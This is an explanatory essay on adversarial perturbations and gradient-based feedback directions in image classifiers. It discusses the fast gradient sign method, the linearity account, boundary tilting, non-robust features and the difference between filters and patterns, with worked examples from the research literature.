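# Adversarial perturbations and feedback directions: can what a vision network responds to be read as visual features?

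## What it means to read a direction as a feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "ostrich" or "tennis ball". Convolutional networks became the standard kind after 2012, when one of them, AlexNet, reached an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The runner-up's error rate was 26.1% (Zeiler and Fergus, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013). Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until most of its labels are correct. Nobody writes a description of an ostrich into the network, and training doesn't produce an explanation of what in a picture determines the label.

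One way to find out what a vision network responds to is to run it backwards. A researcher picks an output, or a single unit inside the network, and computes which pattern of pixel changes would raise it. A feedback direction is any image-space pattern produced by sending a signal back to the pixels in this way, whether through exact derivatives, a modified backward rule or separately learned top-down weights. Some of these patterns look like dog faces or birds' legs. Others look like television static, but adding a trace of one to a photograph is enough to make the network misclassify the photograph. Researchers still disagree about whether either kind of pattern depicts something the network has learned, partly because they use the word "feature" for several different things.

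### From pixels to logits and back

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, $x$. Zeiler and Fergus's network takes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. A direction $d$ is a second list of the same length, whose entries set how much each colour value rises or falls relative to the others. Adding a small multiple of $d$ to $x$ gives a new image, $x + \alpha d$. Because $d$ has one entry for every colour value, people can display it as an image too, usually with mid-grey meaning "no change".

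The network processes $x$ in layers. Its first layer holds 96 filters, each a 7-by-7 grid of weights. The network slides a filter across the image, multiplies the pixels under it by the weights and sums the products, so the response is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. A ReLU then passes positive responses and sets negative ones to zero; its on-off state is called its gate. Max pooling keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. Later layers repeat the procedure on the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_c$. A final formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities:

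$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The logit, a class's raw score, is often a better starting point than the probability for running the network backwards. The probability of "ostrich" can rise just because the scores of the other classes fall. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw score when they generated images to represent a class.

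The input gradient $g$ lists, for each pixel, how fast a chosen output changes when that pixel changes slightly. If the logit were a plain weighted sum of pixels, $z_c = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient would be the weight list $w$ for every image. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given image it behaves almost like one:

$$z_c(x + \alpha d) \approx z_c(x) + \alpha \, d \cdot g$$

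Backpropagation computes $g$ by applying the chain rule backward from the logit. A convolution passes the gradient back through the same weights it used in the forward pass, with the filter flipped. A ReLU passes the gradient back if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise. Max pooling sends all of the gradient to the position that held the maximum. One backward pass computes every entry of $g$. Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the weights, and computing the input gradient only requires carrying it one step further, to the pixels.

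A two-pixel image shows the arithmetic. Let $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, let two units compute $a = \max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ and $b = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, and let the logit be $z = 3a + 5b$. Unit $a$ is 0.8, and unit $b$ has a negative sum, so its gate is closed and $z = 2.4$. The backward pass starts with the weights 3 and 5, drops the 5 because $b$'s gate is closed, and multiplies the 3 by $a$'s filter $(2, -1)$. The gradient is therefore $(6, -3)$, so brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.06. If the second pixel is 0.6 instead, both gates are open and the gradient becomes $(6 - 5, -3 + 5) = (1, 2)$. Brightening the second pixel now raises the logit instead of lowering it, even though the weights are the same, because the gradient depends on the image as well as the network.

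### One backward pass, two uses

Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient as an explanation. They took the size of each entry, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and displayed the result as a saliency map, an image showing how much each pixel matters to the output. They expected large values to fall on the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained for that task. Their network was trained only on class labels, without object positions. So the gradient carries some information about where the object is.

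In the same month, December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the discovery of adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used an optimiser to approximate the smallest change $r$ that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to the altered image $x + r$, and they found such a change for every sample they tried on every network they studied. In one set of photographs, AlexNet classified every altered image as an ostrich, although people could hardly tell them from the originals. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, which is under two of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary digital image. On handwritten digits, distortions of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, whereas it still classified 51% correctly under Gaussian noise of size 1, which left the digits barely readable. The alterations also carried over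 from one network to another. Digits altered to defeat a simple linear classifier, with an average distortion of 0.1, made two multi-layer networks err in 35.9% and 27.3% of cases, while random noise of the same size caused no errors in either.

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. Virtually every correctly classified image has one, according to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a survey by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), although most networks in practical use withstand random noise until it becomes very strong. Both observations still hold, and theorists still study the phenomenon, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

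Szegedy and colleagues needed a repeated search to find each perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, got by with a single backward pass: their fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. They took the gradient of the training cost where Simonyan and colleagues took that of a logit, but the two are close relatives. With the usual cost for a correct class $y$, $J = -\log p_y$, the chain rule gives

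$$\nabla_x J = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y$$

which is a mixture of logit gradients, with the correct class counting negatively. The saliency map keeps the sizes of the gradient's entries and discards their signs. The attack keeps the signs and discards the sizes.

The same computation produces both a picture of what supposedly matters to the network and a pattern that makes its answer wrong but means nothing to a person. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) describes the problem as a failure of deep networks to behave like simpler models. The weight vector of a linear model, displayed as an image, shows the input that the model responds to most strongly, whereas the gradient of a deep network tends to look noisy or adversarial. Depth cannot fully explain the problem, though. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to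 tell 3s from 7s, and the most damaging perturbation, which is the pattern of signs in its weights, was not readily recognisable as having anything to do with the two digits.

### Four meanings of "feature"

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, the word "feature" has no settled meaning. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that it sometimes names a part of the model, such as a neuron, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve. Borrowing terms from philosophy, they call the part the vehicle and what it represents the content. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several candidates for the part, including single neurons, directions in the space of a layer's activity, and components of circuits. A feedback direction is in pixel space,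 outside the network, so it is not one of these parts. Reading it as a feature means offering it as evidence about content, that is, about the visual pattern that a unit or class score represents.

That reading can involve four separate claims. *Sensitivity* is the weakest: the output changes when the pattern is present. *Prediction* concerns the world more than the network, and means that the pattern goes together with the label in natural images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, build their definition on it. For them a feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, and it is useful if it correlates with the label:

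$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

with $y = 1$ for one class and $y = -1$ for the other, and with $f$ rescaled to mean zero and variance one. Nothing in the formula mentions a network or a human viewer. *Use* means that training gave the network a response to the pattern and that this response contributes to its answers on ordinary images. *Recognition* means that people see the pattern as something: an ear, a wheel, fur.

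Suppose the same camera took every cat photograph in a collection and left a texture across each frame, one brightness step deep and too faint for viewers to notice. A network trained on the collection may come to rely on this texture, since training rewards any signal that separates the classes. As Ilyas and colleagues write, the presence of "a tail" or "ears" "is no more natural to a classifier than ...". For this network, the texture meets the criteria of sensitivity, prediction and use, and fails only recognition. Adding it to a dog photograph may well make the network classify the photograph as a cat, so the same pattern is both a learned feature and an adversarial perturbation.

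The texture is a non-robust feature because it predicts the label in natural data, but a small perturbation can reverse the relation. In real datasets, non-robust features need not result from a poor choice of camera. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes them in medical scans, where they generally look like noise when isolated as images.

In other cases, a different combination of the four claims holds. A second network, trained on the same collection, might rely on the shape of the ears and ignore the texture, even though the texture would still predict "cat". A third might react strongly to some other speckle that never occurs in photographs, because of an accident of its weights. Of the four claims, only sensitivity would be true of that speckle. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks of this kind adversarial bugs and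 separates them from attacks that add or remove predictive patterns. And a method that only traced the outlines in the photograph would produce a cat that people recognise at once, without depending on any network.

### Four tests

Each claim suggests an experiment, though the fit is looser in some cases than in others.

The sensitivity test adds the pattern to an image and measures the output. If the pattern is the exact gradient, the logit is almost certain to rise. Setting $d = g$ in the approximation above gives an increase of $\alpha \lVert g \rVert^2$, which is positive for any nonzero gradient, whether the network is trained or has random weights. The test is more informative when it includes a comparison, such as random noise of equal size, or when the direction comes from a modified backward rule. Such a rule no longer computes the gradient, so the network is not guaranteed to respond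 to the direction it produces.

The generalisation test for prediction checks whether a pattern carries information about the labels of images that were not used to compute it. For a fixed direction $d$, we can compute $d \cdot x$ for each new image $x$ and check whether it correlates with the label. Adversarial perturbations are harder to test because each belongs to its own image. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images towards a wrong class, relabelled them with that class, trained a new network on the result and tested it on unmodified photographs. If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the original network, the new network should learn nothing from them that helps it classify those photographs.

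For the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. If a map stays the same, it cannot show anything the network learned. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a map shows a feature, because the accidental speckle of the third network would change too. The test therefore bears more on whether a pattern is learned than on whether it is used. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that saliency maps can highlight influential regions without revealing how the network represents those pixels and uses them across its layers. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that a method's outcome on the randomisation test also depends on the task and the images.

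The last test is the naming test, in which people look at the pattern and try to say what it shows. It takes the least effort of the four and is by far the most persuasive, which is a reason to be careful with it. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network computes, and a picture that people can name can still be quite unfaithful. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a network nor training data, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. Similarly, in work on language models, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cautions that labeling a feature does not show that the label captures the feature's role in the computation.

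A direction can also fail the naming test and still be a feature. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. A faithful picture of the camera texture would therefore have to be meaningless to people. Szegedy and colleagues had a different reason to doubt the themes that people can name. They collected the images that most strongly activated single units and found that each set shared a visible theme, such as a diagonal stroke in handwritten digits. They then did the same for random mixtures of units, which there was no reason to regard as meaningful, and the themes were just as easy to see.

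## Adversarial examples as sums of many small linear effects

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial perturbations in 2013 but could explain them only by analogy. Misclassified images, they suggested, might lie among ordinary ones as the rational numbers lie among the reals, so rare that a test image is never one of them, yet so dense that every image has one close by. They suspected that the strong non-linearity of deep networks was the cause. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that networks are too linear, so many imperceptible changes that all push the score the same way add up to a large change in the score.

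### The arithmetic of a weighted sum

Take a classifier that is just a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, $z = w \cdot x + b$, and suppose that an attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$. A limit per pixel makes sense because an ordinary digital image stores 256 brightness steps and discards anything finer, so a classifier has no good reason to react to changes below one step. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ moves the score by

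$$w \cdot \eta = \sum_i w_i \eta_i$$

The limit on one pixel doesn't depend on the others, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. Where $w_i$ is positive, the best choice is to raise the pixel by the full $\epsilon$, and where it is negative, to lower it by $\epsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\epsilon |w_i|$. The best perturbation is therefore $\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$, and with $m$ for the mean absolute weight the score moves by

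$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

The largest change to any pixel stays at $\epsilon$ however many pixels there are, while the effect on the score grows with $n$.

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, $n$ is 150,528. Let $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$, which is about one brightness step on the input scale of GoogLeNet, a 2014 ImageNet network. Changing one colour value then moves the score by only 0.00007, but changing all of them moves it by about 10.5. If $z$ is the difference between two logits, a change of 10.5 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by more than 30,000.

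If the signs are instead chosen at random, most of the terms cancel, and if all weights have equal magnitude, the sum is typically $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.03. The aligned pattern produces a sum 388 times as large, although both patterns change every pixel by the same amount. This would explain why networks that withstand strong random noise fail under a tiny chosen change. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", steganography being the hiding of a message in an innocent picture, because the classifier responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when the image is filled with much stronger content.

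Whether a shift of 10.5 is enough depends on how far the score was from the decision threshold to begin with. The label changes only if

$$\epsilon m n > |w \cdot x + b|$$

The argument so far concerns the left side. Several of the later objections concern the right.

### One step on a deep network

Deep networks aren't weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they come close enough. Designers favour units such as the ReLU and the maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums, because nearly linear functions are easy to train. Sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, and the people who use them take care to keep them in the steep middle part, where they too are almost straight. If the training cost $J$ is roughly linear around an image $x$ with correct label $y$, its gradient can take the place of $w$:

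$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. It gives the exact most damaging perturbation for a linear two-class model but is an approximation for a deep network, so its success on deep networks is also a rough test of the conjecture.

The experiments used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

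| Model | Images | $\epsilon$ | Error on perturbed images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (a single linear layer) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

An $\epsilon$ of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so these perturbations are plainly visible. The justification for their size is that an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and people still read the altered digits without difficulty. The GoogLeNet result, in which an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 changed the label of a photograph, is closer to what most people mean by an adversarial example.

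The RBF network provides a contrast because it is far from linear. Its output is high only near a stored template and falls off in every direction. It misclassified more than half of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in these errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. This fits the conjecture, although RBF networks generalise poorly, and every model the team built with enough non-linearity to resist the attack had a high error even on its training data.

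The team also trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of size $\epsilon$, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the adversarial digits, depending on the kind of noise. Training on noise should help little if random patterns nearly cancel along any fixed direction. In another test, the team moved one image of a 4 along the gradient-sign direction by varying amounts and plotted all ten logits. The curves were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of $\epsilon$. If adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets, the wrong labels would have come and gone as $\epsilon$ changed. The plot covers only one image and one network.

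### Why other networks make the same mistake

If the second network's loss is nearly linear, any sufficiently large perturbation that has a positive dot product with its loss gradient will raise its loss, and the exact location matters little. This would explain why perturbations carry over from one network to another. If adversarial examples instead lay in isolated pockets, the second network would need a pocket in the same place, which would be a strange coincidence.

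That explains why the second network errs, but not why it tends to choose the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on a task all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data. To test this, they computed adversarial digits on a deep maxout network and gave those that fooled it to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong class for 54.6% of them, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%. Much of this gap arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. Among the digits each model misclassified, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network on 84.6% and the RBF network on 54.3%.

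The second comparison is the better evidence, with 54.3% as a useful baseline. An RBF network is not a weighted sum of pixels, yet it still picked the same wrong class more than half the time. Some of that agreement may have nothing to do with linearity, because a damaged 4 resembles a 9 more than a 0 under almost any classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attribute it to a strong linear component in the RBF network, which also matched the softmax classifier's mistakes 53.6% of the time. The evidence for their proposal is the remaining gap of 30 percentage points. They claim that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, but not that it explains every shared mistake.

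They also trained twelve maxout networks from different random seeds and averaged their predictions, which should remove any weakness specific to one network. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of digits perturbed to fool all twelve networks together, and 87.9% of digits perturbed to fool just one. So a direction computed from one network was almost as effective against the ensemble as one computed from all twelve. The networks had the same architecture and training data, so the test cannot show how much each of these contributed to the shared weakness.

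### How straight the path is

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions. Within a region, every gate keeps its state, so the output is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. At a border, some gate flips and the weights change, as they did in the two-pixel network of the previous section. The paper's algorithm finds every border that a straight line between two images crosses.

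A photograph and its perturbed copy did not lie in the same linear region, although a strict reading of the linear account implies that they should. The line between them crossed many region borders, and more per unit of distance than a line to a randomly perturbed copy at the same distance. On one of the datasets, the median ratio between the two border densities was 1.36 for normally trained networks, with quartiles of 0.99 and 1.76. The gradient-sign direction was therefore usually less linear than a random one, though not for about a quarter of the images.

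A network can be nearly linear along a path that crosses many region borders if its weights change little at each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge this and agree that the account doesn't need strict linearity. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the regions along the attack's path, and found an average error of over 250%. This means the gradient at the original image describes the network poorly even a short distance along that path.

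This refutes the strict version. It is less damaging to the looser one, because the attack doesn't depend on the whole gradient staying the same. The cost at the end of the path is exactly

$$J(x + \eta) = J(x) + \int_0^1 \eta \cdot \nabla_x J(x + t\eta) \, dt$$

so what counts is the slope along $\eta$, a single number at each point. Thousands of entries of the gradient can change without making that number small or negative, and the 250% figure compares gradients rather than slopes. In favour of the looser version, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, report that the average size of a network's gradients closely tracks its vulnerability, and that the linear term dominates the others for perturbations of practical size. Penalising large gradients during training also made their networks more resistant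 to attacks that take many steps.

The test is more awkward for anyone who wants to read the gradient as a picture. If the gradient changes this much between a photograph and a slightly perturbed copy, then the picture it gives is specific to that photograph and may not apply even to very similar images.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the same change in the image crosses up to five times fewer borders between linear regions in networks trained to resist attack than in ordinary ones. The resistant networks are more linear, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that vulnerable networks are "too linear". But the formula $\epsilon m n$ depends on the size of the weights as well as their number, so the output of a linear function with small weights is hard to change. A network is vulnerable when its output changes steeply compared with the margin by which it makes its decisions.

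Researchers still treat steepness and linearity as the same property. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which studies how to alter images so that networks cannot learn much from them, measures a network's linearity by how much accuracy it loses under the fast gradient sign method. A steep network would lose accuracy on this test whether or not it was unusually linear. A robustly trained network would count as less linear, contrary to what Sotoudeh and Thakur found by counting linear regions.

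### Whether more pixels make it worse

The original argument depended on the effect growing with $n$. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score $w \cdot x$ grows with the number of pixels too, so the ratio between the shift $w \cdot \eta$ and the score stays the same. To show this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise, and trained a linear support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes) at each size. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing the classifier to mislabel 99% of the digits took perturbations of length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Dividing each length by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so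 having 51 times as many pixels did not help the attacker.

They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel on the right a weight near 1. In the inequality above, the 5,000 pixels on the right give a total weight of 5,000, but the score of a black or white half lies 2,500 from the threshold, so the attack fails unless $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.5. A change that large turns the right half grey, which people would also call halfway between the classes. Adding pixels multiplies both sides of the inequality by the same factor, so the required $\epsilon$ stays the same.

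High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough for the shift to overtake the score. Whether the score grows as fast as the shift depends on how well the weights match the image. If they match closely, as in this task and to a large extent for the digits, the products $w_i x_i$ mostly have the same sign and their sum grows in proportion to $n$. If the weights and image are unrelated, the products largely cancel, so the score grows only as $\sqrt{n}$ and the shift overtakes it.

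Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected another part of the argument, the assumption that weights stay the same size as images grow. Networks are usually initialised with a weight variance of $1/n$, so the mean absolute weight shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the shift grows as $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. With $n = 150{,}528$ and every weight at $1/\sqrt{n}$, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 moves the score by 2.7 instead of 10.5. Random signs move it by only 0.007, so the aligned pattern still has 388 times the effect. The researchers proved the square-root growth for a wide class of networks before training. In their experiments, it persisted after training but faded under strong regularisation that penalised large gradients.

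Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits had more pixels but no more detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank high-resolution images to four sizes between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks on images of vegetable seeds, images of food, and synthetic pictures, which had to be classified by the image generator that made them. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change an attack needed to succeed on 90% of the images. From the smallest size to the largest, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and over 20 for the synthetic pictures.

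The number of input values rises 39-fold between those sizes. The typical change per pixel, which is the square root of the mean squared change, fell by a factor of about 2.4 for food and 4.5 or slightly more for the synthetic pictures. The square-root rule would predict a factor of about 6 if the score always had to move by the same amount. The change per pixel therefore shrinks as images get larger, as the rule predicts, but the size of the effect varies with the task. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest where classification relies on weak cues, which would fit the inequality because weak cues leave a small margin to overcome.

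But the number of weights in the first layer cannot be the whole cause. Some of the networks were built on CLIP, an image model that first resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and so always has the same number of inputs. The change needed to fool the undefended version still fell 6.5-fold on the food images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of high-dimensional data or from the way networks are built.

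*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers another recent explanation, based on the size of the region of images that a network assigns to each class. The paper considers the images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence and estimates how many independent directions they can vary in. The estimate for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas natural images of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to any given image, so a small step is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust.

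This need not conflict with the linear account. The images for which $w \cdot x + b$ exceeds a threshold fill an $n$-dimensional half-space, so a linear classifier automatically has regions of this kind. Salvatore and colleagues add a quantity that differs between deep networks and correlates with their robustness.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network instead. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, so that activating one also slightly activates others. In small artificial models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that training for robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they tested only whether training for robustness changed superposition.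 They write that there is no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples.

### What the direction contains

The linear account does not settle what a perturbation depicts. The clearest case is the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to distinguish 3s from 7s. The fast gradient sign method is exact for this classifier, so the sign pattern of its weights, which they found unrecognisable, gives the optimal perturbation rather than a poor estimate of it. Perturbing the digits with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

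The weight direction does carry information about the digits, since the classifier has only its weights and one constant, and it separates the two classes with 98.4% accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues don't claim otherwise. By the previous section's criteria, the direction meets sensitivity, prediction and use, and at most fails recognition. Their explanation of transfer also requires such information, because they argue that learning algorithms generalise and therefore arrive at similar weights when trained on different subsets of the data. The linear account explains why a small change has a large effect, but not why the weights have the values they do, so it is compatible with the direction being a non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

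Tanay and Griffin dispute the claim that the weights look meaningless to people. They say that the weights, displayed as an image, look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. Part of the disagreement is over whether to look at the weights or only at their signs. The sign pattern gives a nearly irrelevant pixel in the corner the same strength as a decisive one in the middle, so it can look like noise even when the weights have a visible shape. A perturbation that looks meaningless may therefore come from a gradient that looks more meaningful.

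Tanay and Griffin offer a different explanation, boundary tilting, for the faint, finely speckled perturbations that fool GoogLeNet. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Because they vary so little in the latter directions, a classifier can have large weights there without any effect on its answers for natural images.

Suppose images have two pixels, with brightness measured from mid-grey. The first pixel is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second is always 0. The weights $(1, 0)$ separate the classes and put each image a distance of 1 from the boundary. The weights $(1, 10)$ give every image in the data the same score as before, but they tilt the boundary so that it is only about 0.1 away. The shortest route to it changes the first pixel by about 0.01 and the second by about 0.1. Almost all of the perturbation is therefore in the second pixel,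 which is constant in the data and carries no information about the class.

Real data are rarely so flat, but Tanay and Griffin calculate that the boundary can still tilt a long way while changing few labels. If the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the flat direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of normally distributed data. They measure the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the difference between the two class averages. On the 3s and 7s, the angle grew from about 4 degrees under strong regularisation to about 83 degrees under weak regularisation. As it grew, the weights changed from a readable difference of digits to what looked like random noise, and the perturbations became harder to see. All of these classifiers were linear, so the noisy look came from weak regularisation.

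Tanay and Griffin interpret the strong tilts as overfitting, because the weakly regularised classifiers did worse on new digits. Two of their other results fit this less well, because strongly tilted classifiers also performed well on new data. Rescaling every pixel to the same variance before training gave a classifier tilted by about 85 degrees with a test error of only 1.2%, and a related transformation gave one tilted by 90 degrees with an error of 1.5%. Both did slightly better than the best classifier trained on raw pixels. For deep networks, Tanay and Griffin offer tilting only as a hypothesis, because the perturbations look similar.

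Later theory supports the linear explanation for small networks. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers training images that vary in only a limited set of directions. Gradient descent changes each first-layer unit's weights by adding multiples of the training images, so it cannot alter the part of the weights perpendicular to all of them. That part keeps its random initial values, and the proof uses it to build a perturbation that reverses the network's answer. Displayed as an image, such a perturbation would show those random values.

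Untrained networks are also vulnerable. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves the claim in its title and also shows that, for ReLU units, a single direction works across different images. This direction is the sum of the first-layer weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the gradient-step result to random networks with more layers. A successful attack is therefore not evidence that its direction reflects something the network learned. Transfer between networks is better evidence, because two networks with independent random weights would have nearly perpendicular directions, so a perturbation made for one should have little effect on the other.

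## Why a detector's weights need not look like what it detects

The adversarial directions of an untrained network reflect only its random weights. Training can also produce units whose weights look nothing like what they detect, and in the simplest case those weights are the best possible.

### Cancelling a distractor

Take two pixels and a unit that should report a quantity $s$, which affects only the first pixel. A second quantity $d$, such as haze over the whole scene, brightens both pixels equally:

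$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The first pixel alone does not measure $s$ reliably, because a high value may be due to haze. The weights $(1, -1)$ give $x_1 - x_2 = s$ exactly, however thick the haze is. Displayed as an image, these weights are a bright pixel next to a dark one. The signal's pattern is instead $(1, 0)$, because raising $s$ by 1 brightens the first pixel by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The second pixel has a large weight only because it measures the haze that the unit has to subtract.

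Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings, and they call a quantity like $d$ a distractor. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues brought the example to vision networks in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), where they call the weights the filter to distinguish them from the pattern. If the haze affects the second pixel only a tenth as strongly, the weights have to be $(1, -10)$, and a picture of them shows almost only the second pixel, although the signal hasn't changed. If instead the haze stays equal and the signal also brightens the second pixel by half a unit, the weights become $(2, -2)$, which give the same picture as the original weights. The direction of the weights therefore depends mostly on the distractor, and nobody can work out the pattern from the weights alone.

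Recovering the pattern takes data. For an output $\hat{y} = w \cdot x$, the question is how much each pixel changes on average when the output rises by one, which is the slope of an ordinary regression:

$$a = \frac{\text{Cov}(x, \hat{y})}{\text{Var}(\hat{y})} = \frac{\text{Cov}(x)\, w}{\text{Var}(\hat{y})}$$

Let $s$ and $d$ be independent, with variances 1 and 4. Then

$$\text{Cov}(x)\, w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

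The output has variance 1, so $a = (1, 0)$, as it should be. Brain researchers use this correction to find where a signal comes from. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies it to a speech decoder to see which cortical areas contributed. *Decoding Vigilance with NIRS* predicts reaction times from optical measurements of the brain and warns that channels containing only correlated noise can receive strong weights because they "clean" other channels.

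The example complicates the generalisation test from the first section, which checks whether $d \cdot x$ correlates with the label on new images for a fixed direction $d$. The filter passes perfectly because $w \cdot x$ equals $s$, even though the filter is a bad picture of the signal. The pattern is a good picture but predicts $s$ much less well, because $a \cdot x$ is just the first pixel, whose correlation with $s$ is 0.45. An attacker would also use the filter, since the shortest change that lowers the output by one is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, with a length of 0.71, compared with a length of 1 along the pattern. Half of this change's effect comes from the second pixel, which contains no information about $s$.

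Cancellation is another possible explanation for the tilted boundaries in the previous section. With two classes, the covariance between the pixels and the label is proportional to the difference between the class averages. For a classifier fitted by least squares, that difference is exactly the pattern, so the tilt that Tanay and Griffin measured is the angle between filter and pattern. They interpreted large tilts as overfitting, but the weights $(1, -10)$ are tilted by 84 degrees and are perfect for their task. Cancellation would explain why rescaling the pixels gave Tanay and Griffin a classifier that was tilted by about 85 degrees but made fewer errors than their best one on raw pixels.

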